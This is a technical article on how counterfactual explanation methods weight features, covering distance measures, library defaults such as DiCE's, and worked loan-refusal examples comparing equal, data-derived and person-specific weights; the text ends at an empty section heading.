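# Equal and weighted treatment of features in counterfactual explanations

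## What a counterfactual search minimises

A counterfactual explanation of a single decision by a machine-learning model describes a changed version of a person's data for which the model would have given the output the person wanted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies could give such explanations to people subject to automated decisions without disclosing how the model works inside. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have offered it at £45,000. The applicant's actual data, including the £30,000 income, are the factual instance, where the search starts.

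People who receive such an explanation often also want recourse, a set of recommended changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Beretta's doctoral thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), uses a failed calculus exam to show that explanation and recourse can differ. Ticking A in question 3 and B in question 6 would have earned a pass, which explains the mark but is useless for next week's resit, where the better advice is to revise derivatives and integrals. If the features do not influence one another, explanation and recourse coincide, because the recommended action is just the difference between the actual and counterfactual profiles. Many search methods make that assumption and so compute both in the same way.

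A refused applicant usually has many counterfactuals. A higher income might reverse the decision, as might a longer record with one employer, or smaller increases in both. A method therefore needs a cost function, a formula that scores how demanding each change would be for the person, and it returns the candidate with the lowest score it can find. The cost function is usually a distance from the factual instance.

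### The objective

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the factual instance, *x′* for a candidate, *y′* for the desired output and *d* for the distance. Wachter and colleagues look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, the second is the distance from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. Read literally, the maximum over λ makes the penalty infinite for any candidate that misses *y′*, so the solution is the nearest candidate that produces *y′*.

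In practice, the search approximates this with a loop, described by Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*. The search starts from a random profile and minimises the sum for a modest λ. While the model's output is further from *y′* than a chosen tolerance ε, it raises λ by a fixed step and minimises again. With a small λ, the search finds profiles that resemble the applicant but that the bank may still refuse. Raising λ pushes it towards approval but leads to bigger changes. The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

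*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives the constrained version as the classic definition, in which the search minimises the distance subject to the model returning the desired output. It adds that this form is still widely used. In the constrained form, only the ratios between feature weights matter, because multiplying the whole distance by ten leaves the same candidate closest. With a fixed λ, the same multiplication makes the output penalty ten times lighter relative to the distance, and the search may settle on a profile that the bank would still refuse.

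DiCE, an open-source library that later benchmarks include, uses a fixed balance. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, who built DiCE and described it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), put the multiplier on the distance instead of the output penalty and set it to 0.5. Because DiCE returns several counterfactuals at once, they add a term that rewards variety. They also replace the squared penalty with a hinge loss. If the desired output is 1 and the model approves anything above 0.5, a squared penalty keeps pulling the candidate towards 1 after approval, which makes the recommended changes larger for no benefit. The hinge loss falls to zero once the model's raw score passes 1, which for a logistic output is a probability of about 0.73.

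### Distances and the units they add up

Three distances are common in counterfactual searches. L1 adds up the absolute changes in each feature. L2 is the square root of the sum of squared changes. L0 counts how many features have changed, regardless of the size of each change. L2 penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so it tends to spread changes across many features, whereas L1 tends to concentrate them in a few.

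L1 and L2 run into trouble with units as soon as the data mix pounds with years. The common remedy is to divide each feature's change by some measure of how much that feature varies in the data. Wachter and colleagues suggest L1 divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get it, take the median of the feature, work out how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps:

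$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) lets a feature that varies a lot across people change by a large amount while the profile still counts as close, and a few extreme values barely affect the result. If more than half of the people share one value, as they might for the number of missed payments, the MAD is zero and the software has to substitute something else. Others divide by the standard deviation, or by the range, which amounts to rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use the range because differences in magnitude between features would otherwise distort the distance.

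The choice of distance measure changes the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With raw squared L2, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With squared L2 scaled by the standard deviation, it returned 2.9 and 34.1. With L1 scaled by the MAD, it left the grade-point average unchanged and returned an exam score of 34.9. Grade-point averages span a few points and exam scores several tens, so in raw units a change of one grade point adds no more to the distance than a change of one exam mark.

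To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the refused applicant would get the loan with £15,000 more income, three more years in the current job, or any equivalent mix, with £5,000 counting as one year. Among the bank's past customers, income has a MAD of £10,000, a standard deviation of £30,000 (inflated by a few very high earners) and a range of £300,000. Years in the job have a MAD of 2.5, a standard deviation of 4 and a range of 30. All distances are L1.

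| Change divided by | Cost of £15,000 more income | Cost of three more years | Cheaper advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (pounds and years) | 15,000 | 3 | stay in the job |
| MAD | 1.5 | 1.2 | stay in the job |
| standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.75 | raise income |
| range | 0.05 | 0.1 | raise income |

Each scaling sets how much extra income adds the same distance as one more year in the job: £4,000 under the MAD, £7,500 under the standard deviation, £10,000 under the range and £1 in raw units. In the model, one more year has the same effect as £5,000 of income. If the scaling's figure is below £5,000, the search recommends staying in the job; if above, it recommends more income. Combining the two changes never gives a shorter distance here than the better single change, because the distance and the model's trade-off are both linear.

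So a scaled distance is already a weighted one. With $s_k$ for whichever measure of spread the method uses, the general form is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \theta_k\,\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{s_k}$$

where θ is the extra feature weight that Mc Grath and colleagues put into the formula; a larger θ makes changing that feature dearer. What papers call an unweighted distance has every θ equal to 1. Its effective weights are then $1/s_k$, and they come from how much other people differ from one another on each feature. Mc Grath and colleagues object that this treats every feature as equally important and equally open to change.

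### Categories

Features such as occupation and marital status have no natural distances between their categories. Numbering the categories would make a move from category 1 to category 4 count three times as much as a move from 1 to 2, only because of the order of the list. Most methods instead use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Any switch turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the L1 distance over those columns is always 2. Mothilal and colleagues define the distance more simply, as 1 if the category differs and 0 if it does not.

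Under either rule, changing a school certificate to a doctorate adds the same distance as changing it to a bachelor's degree, or as changing occupation. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing distances on how common each category is in the data, but rejected this because frequency may have little to do with difficulty. A new degree is hard to get however many people hold one. The flat distance also leaves out this difficulty. Mothilal and colleagues prefer an interface in which users enter their own preferences, with the flat distance as a fallback.

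Gradient-based search can give a categorical feature a value that matches no category. In the law school data, race is coded as 0 or 1, but Wachter and colleagues' first runs returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and keeping the closer result. DiCE uses one column per category and penalises candidates whose columns for a feature do not sum to 1. At the end, it picks the category whose column has the largest value.

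### What the libraries do unless told otherwise

Artelt and colleagues note that many toolboxes default to a p-norm, the family that includes L1 and L2. DiCE is more elaborate, and its behaviour depends on whether the user runs random sampling, a genetic algorithm, gradient descent, or a lookup of real data points through a k-d tree (an index for finding near neighbours). According to DiCE's reference pages, the default weight is the inverse of the MAD for a continuous feature and 1 for a categorical feature. The multiplier on the whole distance is 0.5 in the gradient search and 0.2 in the general interface, and the random and k-d tree searches do not use it.

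Users can replace the default weights by passing a list of feature names and numbers. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* demonstrates this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars and a 22-year-old woman who works 45 hours a week. With each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the default weight is about seven for age and about three times that for weekly hours, while changing a category has a weight of 1. Ages in the data run from 17 to 90, so ageing about ten years, or working about five more hours a week, adds as much to the distance as changing one category. The developers admit that this sounds odd, since nobody can change their age, and explain that the weight reflects only how spread out ages are. Setting both weights to 1 gave worse results, with most of the counterfactuals pushing age and hours to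 the ends of their ranges. This is expected, because ageing from 22 to 90 then adds only 0.93 to the distance, less than a change of occupation.

Manual weights also have less effect in some parts of the library than a user might expect. In the source code of DiCE's genetic search, the distance term covers only continuous features. Categorical features enter through a separate count of changed features, so a manual weight on education doesn't affect how the search ranks candidates. The code divides the distance by the sum of the weights, so only their ratios matter here. It also computes the inverse MAD in the feature's original units and rounds it to two decimals, which gives zero for any feature with a MAD above 200. If income has a MAD of £10,000, for example, the inverse is 0.0001, and a raise of any size adds nothing to the distance. A GitHub user reported that the documented weights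 argument produces an error with the random search.

### Constraints and measures

Some changes should be ruled out entirely. A hard constraint does this by preventing a feature from changing, or from changing beyond a limit. In *CARLA*, a library for benchmarking recourse methods, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues express this as a set of admissible changes that the search must stay within. For instance, age might be fixed, and a person might be allowed to gain a doctorate but not lose one. DiCE has one setting for which features may vary and another for their permitted ranges. A soft constraint penalises a change without ruling it out, and a feature weight is the simplest kind. Beretta combines both in one formula by adding a penalty to the cost for each violated constraint, with an infinite penalty for the hard ones. Enough hard constraints can leave a person with no recommendation,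 whereas finite weights only reorder the candidates.

Actionability requires that a recommendation change only features the person could change, such as job skills, rather than date of birth. Methods usually enforce this with hard constraints.

Validity is the share of recommendations that get the desired output from the model, but papers count it differently. Mothilal and colleagues divide the number of distinct working counterfactuals by the number requested. Yuan and colleagues request five per person and count a success if at least one works and respects the hard constraints. If one of the five does both and the other four don't work, the method scores 20% by the first count and 100% by the second.

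Proximity is the distance between the factual instance and the counterfactual, without person-specific weights. Studies often report it separately for continuous features, as MAD-scaled L1 distance, and for categorical features, as the share that changed. Sparsity is how few features the recommendation changes. Papers differ on whether higher or lower values are better. Mothilal and colleagues define both measures so that higher is better, while for Yuan and colleagues lower is better.

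Plausibility is how well the recommended profile fits the distribution of real data. A million-pound salary in an entry-level job is implausible even if the model would approve it. Yuan and colleagues measure plausibility by how close the profile lies to the training data. A profile can be close to the applicant's and still be implausible. Wachter and colleagues point out that, with image classifiers, a change too small to see can flip the label and produce an image slightly outside the space of real images. L1, L2 and L0 compare a candidate only with the factual instance, so accounting for plausibility requires an additional term or constraint.

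## How equal weights decide which change is recommended

With a linear model, a reader can work out by hand which change a search will return under equal weights. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income, debt and savings, and measures each feature in units of its spread among past customers. One unit is £10,000 of annual income, £4,000 of debt or £2,000 of savings. Adding one unit of income raises the score by 0.5, repaying one unit of debt raises it by 0.4, and adding one unit of savings raises it by 0.3. A refused applicant is 0.6 short of the threshold. These figures are invented.

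In symbols, $b_j$ is the coefficient of feature *j*, $\delta_j$ the change in it, $w_j$ its weight and *g* the gap to the threshold. Debt has a negative coefficient, and the helpful change in it is also negative, so only the size of $b_j$ matters below. The same algebra covers logistic regression, because a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the underlying linear score (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*). A bank that approves at a probability of 0.8 requires a linear score of about 1.39.

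### L1 picks one feature, L2 spreads the change

Under weighted L1, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_j w_j|\delta_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j b_j\delta_j \ge g$$

Moving feature *j* closes $|b_j|/w_j$ of the gap per unit of distance, however far the feature has already moved. Moving several features closes the gap at an average of their rates, which can't exceed the highest rate. The plan with the smallest total distance therefore moves only the feature with the highest rate, by $g/|b_j|$.

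| Change that closes the gap alone | Distance with equal weights | Distance with weights 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| income up 1.2 units (£12,000) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| debt down 1.5 units (£6,000) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| savings up 2.0 units (£4,000) | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With equal weights, the bank advises the applicant to earn £12,000 more. But she may find a unit of income three times as hard to gain as a unit of debt is to repay, and a unit of savings twice as hard. With weights of 3 for income, 1 for debt and 2 for savings, the bank advises her to repay £6,000 of debt instead.

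With debt and savings both weighted at 1, the recommendation switches from income to debt once the income weight passes 1.25, well before it reaches 3, and stays the same at any higher weight. Rough weights are therefore often good enough under L1, except near a tie, where a small error in one weight can change the recommendation completely.

When a feature reaches its limit before the gap is closed, the search changes a second feature. If the applicant owes only £4,000, repaying all of it closes 0.4 of the gap, and the search moves to income, which has the next-best rate (0.17, against 0.15 for savings). The recommendation is then to repay £4,000 and earn £4,000 more. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that a weighted L1 search on a linear model is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves exactly, and limits like this one can be added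 as constraints.

L2 behaves differently because each further step in a feature costs more than the step before. If the search minimises $\sum_j w_j\delta_j^2$, setting the derivatives to zero gives $w_j\delta_j$ in proportion to $b_j$, and the size of the gap fixes the rest:

$$\delta_j = g\,\frac{b_j/w_j}{\sum_k b_k^2/w_k}$$

With equal weights, the sum in the denominator is 0.5, and the changes are 0.60 units of income, 0.48 of debt and 0.36 of savings, or £6,000 more income, £1,920 of debt repaid and £720 more in savings. With weights of 3, 1 and 2, the sum is about 0.288, and the changes are 0.35, 0.83 and 0.31 units, or roughly £3,470, £3,330 and £620. If the software puts the weight inside the square, the changes are proportional to $b_j/w_j^2$ instead, so a weight of 3 has the effect of a weight of 9. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the equal-weight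 case, in which the person moves straight along the model's coefficient vector.

Anyone who knows the weights can multiply each change in an L2 recommendation by its weight and get numbers in the ratio 0.5 : 0.4 : 0.3, the same ratio as the bank's coefficients. Otto and colleagues prove that when the distance is smooth, as L2 is, one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear model exactly. For L1, their bound is one query more than the number of features, or four queries for this bank.

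### Where equal-weight advice comes from

With every weight at 1, the L1 recommendation is to change the feature with the largest $|b_j|$. The bank measures features in units of spread, so $b_j$ is the model's coefficient per pound multiplied by the number of pounds in a unit. The recommendation therefore depends on both the model and the spread of other people's data.

The applicant's circumstances determine how large a change is needed but not which feature to change, because the feature with the best rate is the same for everyone. This bank would advise every refused applicant to earn more, whether a surgeon with large card debts or a pensioner on a fixed income, unless someone has set a limit that rules it out. A nonlinear model's slopes depend on the applicant's feature values, so the recommended change can vary from person to person, but that variation still comes from the model.

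Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call scaling by the data alone "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of the person who has to act, because two lenders with different customers may give different explanations. Suppose another lender uses the same scoring formula in pounds, but its customers' incomes are half as spread out, so a unit of income is £5,000. A unit of income then adds only 0.25 to the score. Reducing debt now raises the score most per unit, so this lender advises the applicant to repay £6,000.

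Whoever sets up the search therefore has some control over the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused credit applicant, and their explanations vary widely.

### Influence and difficulty

Mc Grath and colleagues object to equal treatment on two grounds. They argue that features differ in how much they influence the prediction, which depends on the model, and in how hard they are to change, which depends on the person.

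The derivation above weakens the claim about influence, at least for linear models, because an equal-weight search already favours influential features. Changing a feature with little influence barely closes the gap. Giving influential features smaller weights counts their influence twice. If each weight is $1/|b_j|$, the L1 rates become $b_j^2$, or 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, and income is favoured by a wider margin. Under L2, the changes go from (0.60, 0.48, 0.36) to about (0.69, 0.44, 0.25). Mc Grath and colleagues wanted shorter explanations, and weights of this kind did shorten theirs somewhat. But these weights concentrate the recommended change on the influential features, which doesn't make the advice easier to follow.

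Neither the model nor the spread of the data shows how difficult a change is for a particular person. Mc Grath and colleagues give the example that some people can more easily save more, while others can more easily cut their spending. They also mention the number of missed payments in the last six months, which is in the past and can't be changed.

Weighting by influence and weighting by difficulty often have opposite effects. Income is the most influential feature in the example and also the hardest for this applicant to change, so influence weights lower the penalty for changing it and difficulty weights raise it. Combining the two can override her judgement. If she finds income 1.4 times as hard to change as debt, difficulty weights alone give income a rate of 0.36 and debt a rate of 0.40, so the recommendation is to change debt. Dividing each weight by the feature's coefficient as well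 changes the rates to 0.18 and 0.16, and the recommendation returns to income.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a more extreme case. A system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, but would not have warned him if he were female. His sex strongly influences the decision but is useless as advice. The paper's search tries sets of features in order of score change per unit of cost, which for a single feature in a linear model is again the ratio $|b_j|/w_j$. Giving sex an infinite cost removes it from the search, which then moves to many small, low-cost changes, such as changes in daily habits.

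They also show that a feature's influence on the score can differ from its influence on the decision. In one example, three yes-or-no features are all set to 1, the score is $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, and the decision is positive whenever the score is at least 1. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features by averaging each one's effect over every order of adding them, gives $A_3$ an importance of 10 and the other two 6 each. But switching off $A_3$ only lowers the score from 22 to 2, which leaves the decision unchanged. The decision reverses only when both $A_1$ and $A_2$ are switched off. Giving $A_3$ a low weight because SHAP ranks it highest would therefore favor changing a feature that has no effect on the decision.

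Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish plausible changes, which are possible in reality, from changes that a particular person can achieve. More education is plausible, unlike getting younger, but it may be out of reach for a given applicant. They also argue against using the spread between people, because a person has to move from where they are now. Their own distance compares a recommended change with changes that real people went through over time, and can divide each feature by how much those changes vary. If the incomes of this bank's customers typically changed by £2,500 over a year, a unit of income would be £2,500 instead of £10,000, its coefficient would fall to 0.125, and even equal weights would favour changing debt. Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that records of past changes don't show whether people meant to make them.

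Giving each feature its own weight also assumes that people change features one at a time. Barocas and colleagues point out that one action may change several features. Getting a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so an applicant who follows the advice to earn more may still be refused. Waiting for a pay rise increases both income and length of employment, so a smaller rise than the explanation specified may be enough. Feature weights cannot be used to distinguish a new job from a pay rise, because the recommendation in both cases is a higher income. People also consider more than difficulty. A higher income is useful for much more than getting this loan, and some applicants would choose the harder change for that reason.

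In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of changes that would get a rejected loan approved. Two participants in the pilot ranked five features by how willing they were to change them. Both put the loan amount first, but one put credit score second and the other put it last. When preferences differ this much, weights that fit the average applicant may fit few actual applicants.

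### Difficulty that varies within a feature

Even if the applicant supplied the weights, a single weight per feature could not reflect how the difficulty of a change depends on the starting value. Wang, Ding and colleagues observe in *The Skyline of Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Decision Models* that raising an exam score from 50 to 60 is easier than raising it from 90 to 100. A weighted L1 distance treats both changes as equal, at ten times the weight. Raising the weight to suit the student on 90 would overstate the difficulty for the student on 50.

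One remedy is to measure changes by rank. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, compute a cost from the share of the population that lies above the person before and after the change. With *Q* for the percentile written as a fraction, the size of the cost for one feature is

$$\left|\log\frac{1-Q(x')}{1-Q(x)}\right|$$

The formula from Ustun and colleagues gives a move from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income a difficulty of about 0.11, and a move from the 90th to the 95th about 0.69. This suits features that people try to raise, but not debt, because the formula treats going from the 10th percentile down to the 5th as easier than going from the 50th to the 45th. A lender would have to rank debt from highest to lowest. Although difficulty varies within a feature, the default weights features equally, so the same percentile change counts the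 same in each one. Ustun and colleagues say that this assumes all features are equally hard to change, and suggest that an expert could rate each feature against a baseline one.

People also describe abrupt limits that a smooth curve would not produce. One of Choudhury and colleagues' participants would not accept a recommendation to raise a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another thought income could not rise by more than 20% without a change of job. Suppose the applicant in the loan example can earn up to £5,000 more (half a unit) fairly easily, but would have to change jobs to earn more than that. Suppose also that extra income has a weight of 1 per unit up to £5,000 and 5 per unit beyond it, while debt has a weight of 1 per unit throughout. The plan with the lowest weighted total is to earn £5,000 more and repay £3,500. Its total is 1.375, compared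 with 1.5 for repaying £6,000 and 4 for earning £12,000 more. With a single weight on income, L1 could produce this plan only if income and debt tied exactly, because otherwise the search puts the whole change on one of them.

Software can handle costs like these. Ustun and colleagues let each feature take only a grid of values and store a separate cost for every value, so the cost can follow any shape, including steps. An integer programme, which chooses among whole options instead of continuous amounts, then finds the combination with the lowest total cost. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second. Getting the costs is the hard part, because someone has to supply many for each feature instead of one weight, and most applicants have never thought about how hard it would be to get a fourth £5,000.

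### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no information from the applicant, and a bank can apply them to every refusal without human involvement. Asking applicants for more information may not work well. Asemota and Hooker warn that there may be too many features for anyone to set constraints in a principled way, and that people may know too little about the prediction task or bring in social bias. Weights guessed by somebody else may do worse than equal weights. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, the researchers used the same weights for everybody, and participants chose the recommendation those weights favoured only about 36% of the time. Wachter and colleagues defend their scaled distance only as a "sensible first choice", to be refined for the subject and the task.

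A more principled defence is that the bank should not guess what the applicant's life is like. Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox. To respect a person's autonomy by giving advice they can use, the lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, but collecting that information would intrude on that autonomy. A lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the person's interest, so it could also use the information for its own profit.

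This is a good argument against lenders inferring weights, but a weaker one for equal weights. Setting every weight to 1 still assumes that the applicant finds gaining £10,000 of income exactly as hard as repaying £4,000 of debt. Wang and colleagues avoid setting any exchange rate between features. Their method returns every working change that no other working change beats, where one change beats another if it changes no feature by more and at least one by less. One extra year of education beats two, but neither one extra year nor a £5,000 raise beats the other. The person then searches the list using their own limits. The list can be very long. In the loan example, it contains every mixture of more income, less debt and more savings that exactly closes the gap. The applicant still has to choose, but she makes the choice herself after seeing the options.

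The best case for equal weights is for people who want to check a decision rather than change the next one. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. How hard a feature is to change matters only for the last of these aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) similarly distinguishes recourse from contestability, which means giving a person enough information to demand that the bank revoke a past decision.

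One use of a counterfactual is to check whether the bank's data are right. Wachter and colleagues argue that L1 suits this purpose because adding up scaled changes is equivalent to assuming that errors in the features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones are not vanishingly rare. The nearest counterfactual is then the most probable set of errors that would account for the refusal. It matters how likely it is that someone typed the income wrongly, not how hard it would be for the applicant to earn more. Strictly, though, each feature should then be scaled by the typical size of its errors, and the spread of incomes across customers is a poor estimate of the typical error in income.

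Measuring everyone's changes in the same way also lets an auditor check whether a model treats groups of people alike. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on a full dataset and another on the same data without anyone under 35. They then measured how many percentiles each person would have to move on the feature that changed most. For young adults, the median was 14 percentiles with the full model and 66 with the other. If each person had their own weights, part of a difference like that might come from the applicants' preferences instead of the model.

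The audit argument matters most for race and other protected characteristics. In Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment, the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which exposed the model's dependence on race. A search built for practical advice would have held race constant, or heavily penalized changing it, and returned changes in grades or scores alone. Barocas and colleagues worry that explanations built around the easiest changes will mislead people by suggesting that a decision depended on things they control. They contrast these explanations with the notices of principal reasons that US credit law requires, where the features to highlight may be those that people cannot change.

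Equal weights don't guarantee that a protected feature will show up, however. Suppose the loan model also had an indicator for ethnic group worth 0.45, nearly as much as a unit of income, and switching it counted as a change of 1. Switching it would leave 0.15 of the gap, which would take another 0.3 units of income to close, for a total change of 1.3. Earning £12,000 more counts as 1.2, so the search would return that, and the explanation would not mention ethnic group. An auditor would do better to change the protected feature on its own and see whether the score moves, or to raise the weights on every other feature so that the search has to use it. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, trained a model on protected features to predict who would pass the bar exam, then used their counterfactuals to reveal its biases.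 Huang and Grote would let refused applicants test a limited number of their own counterfactuals against the model, whatever weights the bank had used for its advice.

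## Weights computed from the data or from the model

A lender can compute weights from past records or from the model, without asking the applicant anything. Mc Grath and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, each of which produces one multiplier θ per feature for the MAD-scaled L1 distance.

### Two ways to fill in the multipliers

One calculation uses the F-value from analysis of variance (ANOVA) to set the same feature weights for every applicant. For each feature, the F-value compares the gap between accepted and refused applicants' averages with the spread within each group. Mc Grath and colleagues wanted the search to concentrate on features with high F-values, so that fewer changes would be needed.

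The other calculation gives each applicant their own weights. It finds the 20 accepted applicants most similar to the refused one, measures how they differ from that person on each feature, and aggregates the differences. The aim was to favour features that people in a similar position have managed to change, but accepted applicants who owe less than the refused one may never have borrowed as much. Asemota and Hooker's distance, which uses changes that people went through over time, comes closer to that aim.

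Mc Grath and colleagues tested both on the HELOC data, anonymised applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Cleaning left 9,870 records with 22 features. They trained four classifiers, with accuracies between 71% and 74%. They then generated counterfactuals for 5,000 applications and measured the average number of features changed.

| Model | Equal weights | F-value weights | Neighbour weights |
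|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| linear support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |
| neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| gradient boosting (many small trees) | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

F-value weights shortened the explanations by 11.2% on average over the four models. The same calculation gives about 2.6% for the neighbour weights. With 5,000 applications, the gains for the two linear models are much too large to be due to chance, but the gain of 0.01 for gradient boosting could easily be. The choice of model mattered far more than the weights. With equal weights, the neural network's explanations changed almost six times as many features as those for gradient boosting.

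The baseline for the linear models is oddly high. It changed 4.86 features for logistic regression, whereas an exact L1 search on a linear model changes only one feature unless that feature hits a limit. Limits that Mc Grath and colleagues set by hand may explain some of this. The rest probably comes from their search method, Nelder–Mead, which often struggles with as many as 22 features. They suggest that weights help the search settle on a local optimum, but leave the idea to later work. If that is right, part of the 11.2% gain comes from making up for a weak optimiser, and weights would help an exact solver less.

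They also did not establish whether people find the shorter explanations easier to understand. They did not measure whether applicants could change the recommended features, although the neighbour weights were meant to achieve this.

### Which way the weight pushes

The printed formula conflicts with the stated purpose of θ. Mc Grath and colleagues write that θ "promotes highly discriminative features", and they build it from F-values, which are large for those features. But the formula multiplies each scaled change by θ, so a larger θ increases the penalty for changing a feature. A search that followed the formula literally would tend to avoid changing the features θ is supposed to promote.

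The refused applicant could get the loan by earning £12,000 more (1.2 units), repaying £6,000 of debt (1.5 units) or saving £4,000 more (2.0 units). Suppose the F-values are 50 for income, 32 for debt and 18 for savings.

| Change | Equal weights | θ = F | θ = 100/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| earn £12,000 more | 1.2 | 60 | 2.4 |
| repay £6,000 | 1.5 | 48 | 4.7 |
| save £4,000 more | 2.0 | 36 | 11.1 |

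Multiplying by the F-value penalizes changes to savings the least, although savings is the least influential feature. To favor changes to income, the formula must invert the F-value, for example by dividing by it or by using one minus the feature's share of all the F-values. The paper specifies neither. Dividing penalizes a unit change in savings 2.8 times as much as a unit change in income, while the share version penalizes it 1.6 times as much. Dividing also gives a feature with an F-value close to zero such a large weight that it works like a hard constraint.

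The neighbour weights have the same problem. If accepted neighbours differ from the applicant mainly in debt, the average difference is largest for debt, so the formula, taken literally, discourages repaying it. A feature on which the neighbours match the applicant exactly would get a weight of zero, so the search could change it without penalty.

The published results don't show which version the software used. One would expect inverted weights to produce shorter explanations, but very unequal weights can do so in either direction because they effectively exclude most features from the search. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose the direction of the weights and check it.

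Even with the inversion, F-values describe the data and not the classifier, so all four classifiers shared the same ones. Each F-value is also computed from a single feature, so savings could have a high F-value just because savers tend to earn more. If it were 100 in the example, the recommendation under the inverted weights would be to save £4,000 more, even though savings has the smallest coefficient in the model.

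### Scores that set the order of the search

Other methods keep the distance unchanged and use scores to decide which features to change first. This avoids the problem of direction, since a high rank can only mean that a feature should be tried early.

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) finds the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar person in the data with the other outcome. It then ranks the features by relevance, using either SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for random variations of one person's data. The algorithm copies the neighbour's values into the applicant's profile one at a time, most relevant first, until the classifier's output changes. In the worst case it copies every value and ends up with the neighbour's own profile, so it always reaches the desired output.

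Suppose the neighbour earns £10,000 more than the refused applicant, owes £2,000 less and has £2,000 more in savings. Copying the neighbour's income closes 0.5 of the 0.6 gap. Copying the debt as well brings the total to 0.7, and the algorithm stops. It overshoots slightly because it copies whole values without adjusting them.

Wiratunga and colleagues tested two feature rankings, one from the applicant's scores and one from the neighbour's. They used a random forest on five datasets: students' use of a Moodle course site, loans from 2015, blood alcohol tests, census incomes and credit card applications. The table gives the average number of features changed when the ranking used the applicant's SHAP scores.

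| Dataset (features) | DiCE | Random order | SHAP order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle (95) | 10.21 | 21.62 | 7.69 |
| Loans (77) | 2.59 | 21.91 | 6.86 |
| Alcohol (5) | 2.53 | 2.16 | 2.11 |
| Income (15) | 2.95 | 2.92 | 2.70 |
| Credit (15) | 2.81 | 3.18 | 2.48 |

Feature order matters a great deal with dozens of features but very little with five. DiCE changed fewer features than the SHAP order on the loan data, but it made larger changes on every dataset. Its average change per altered feature was between 0.63 and 0.85, compared with 0.08 to 0.36 for the SHAP order, with continuous features rescaled from 0 to 1 and any switch of category counted as 1.

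On the Moodle data, Wiratunga and colleagues also ranked features with a chi-squared test, which gave every student the same ranking. Counterfactuals found with this ranking needed 12.27 changes, compared with 7.69 for SHAP scores computed for each student. This is evidence against global weights such as F-values, though the dataset covers only 74 students.

The nearest neighbour still comes from a plain Euclidean distance, which weights every feature equally. The relevance scores only determine how much of that neighbour to copy. If the neighbour differs from the applicant mainly in income, no ranking of the features will produce advice about debt.

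The ranking also depends on the explainer. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) computes scores from the splits inside a random forest, whereas LIME and SHAP only vary the inputs. When the forest was retrained with different random seeds, the Local MDI+ rankings changed less than those of LIME and SHAP. With an unstable ranking, the same applicant could get different advice after routine retraining.

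The idea also applies to text. *FitCF* (2025) finds the words that contributed most to a classifier's label and puts them into a prompt for a language model, which rewrites the passage to get a different label.

### Pruning a counterfactual that already exists

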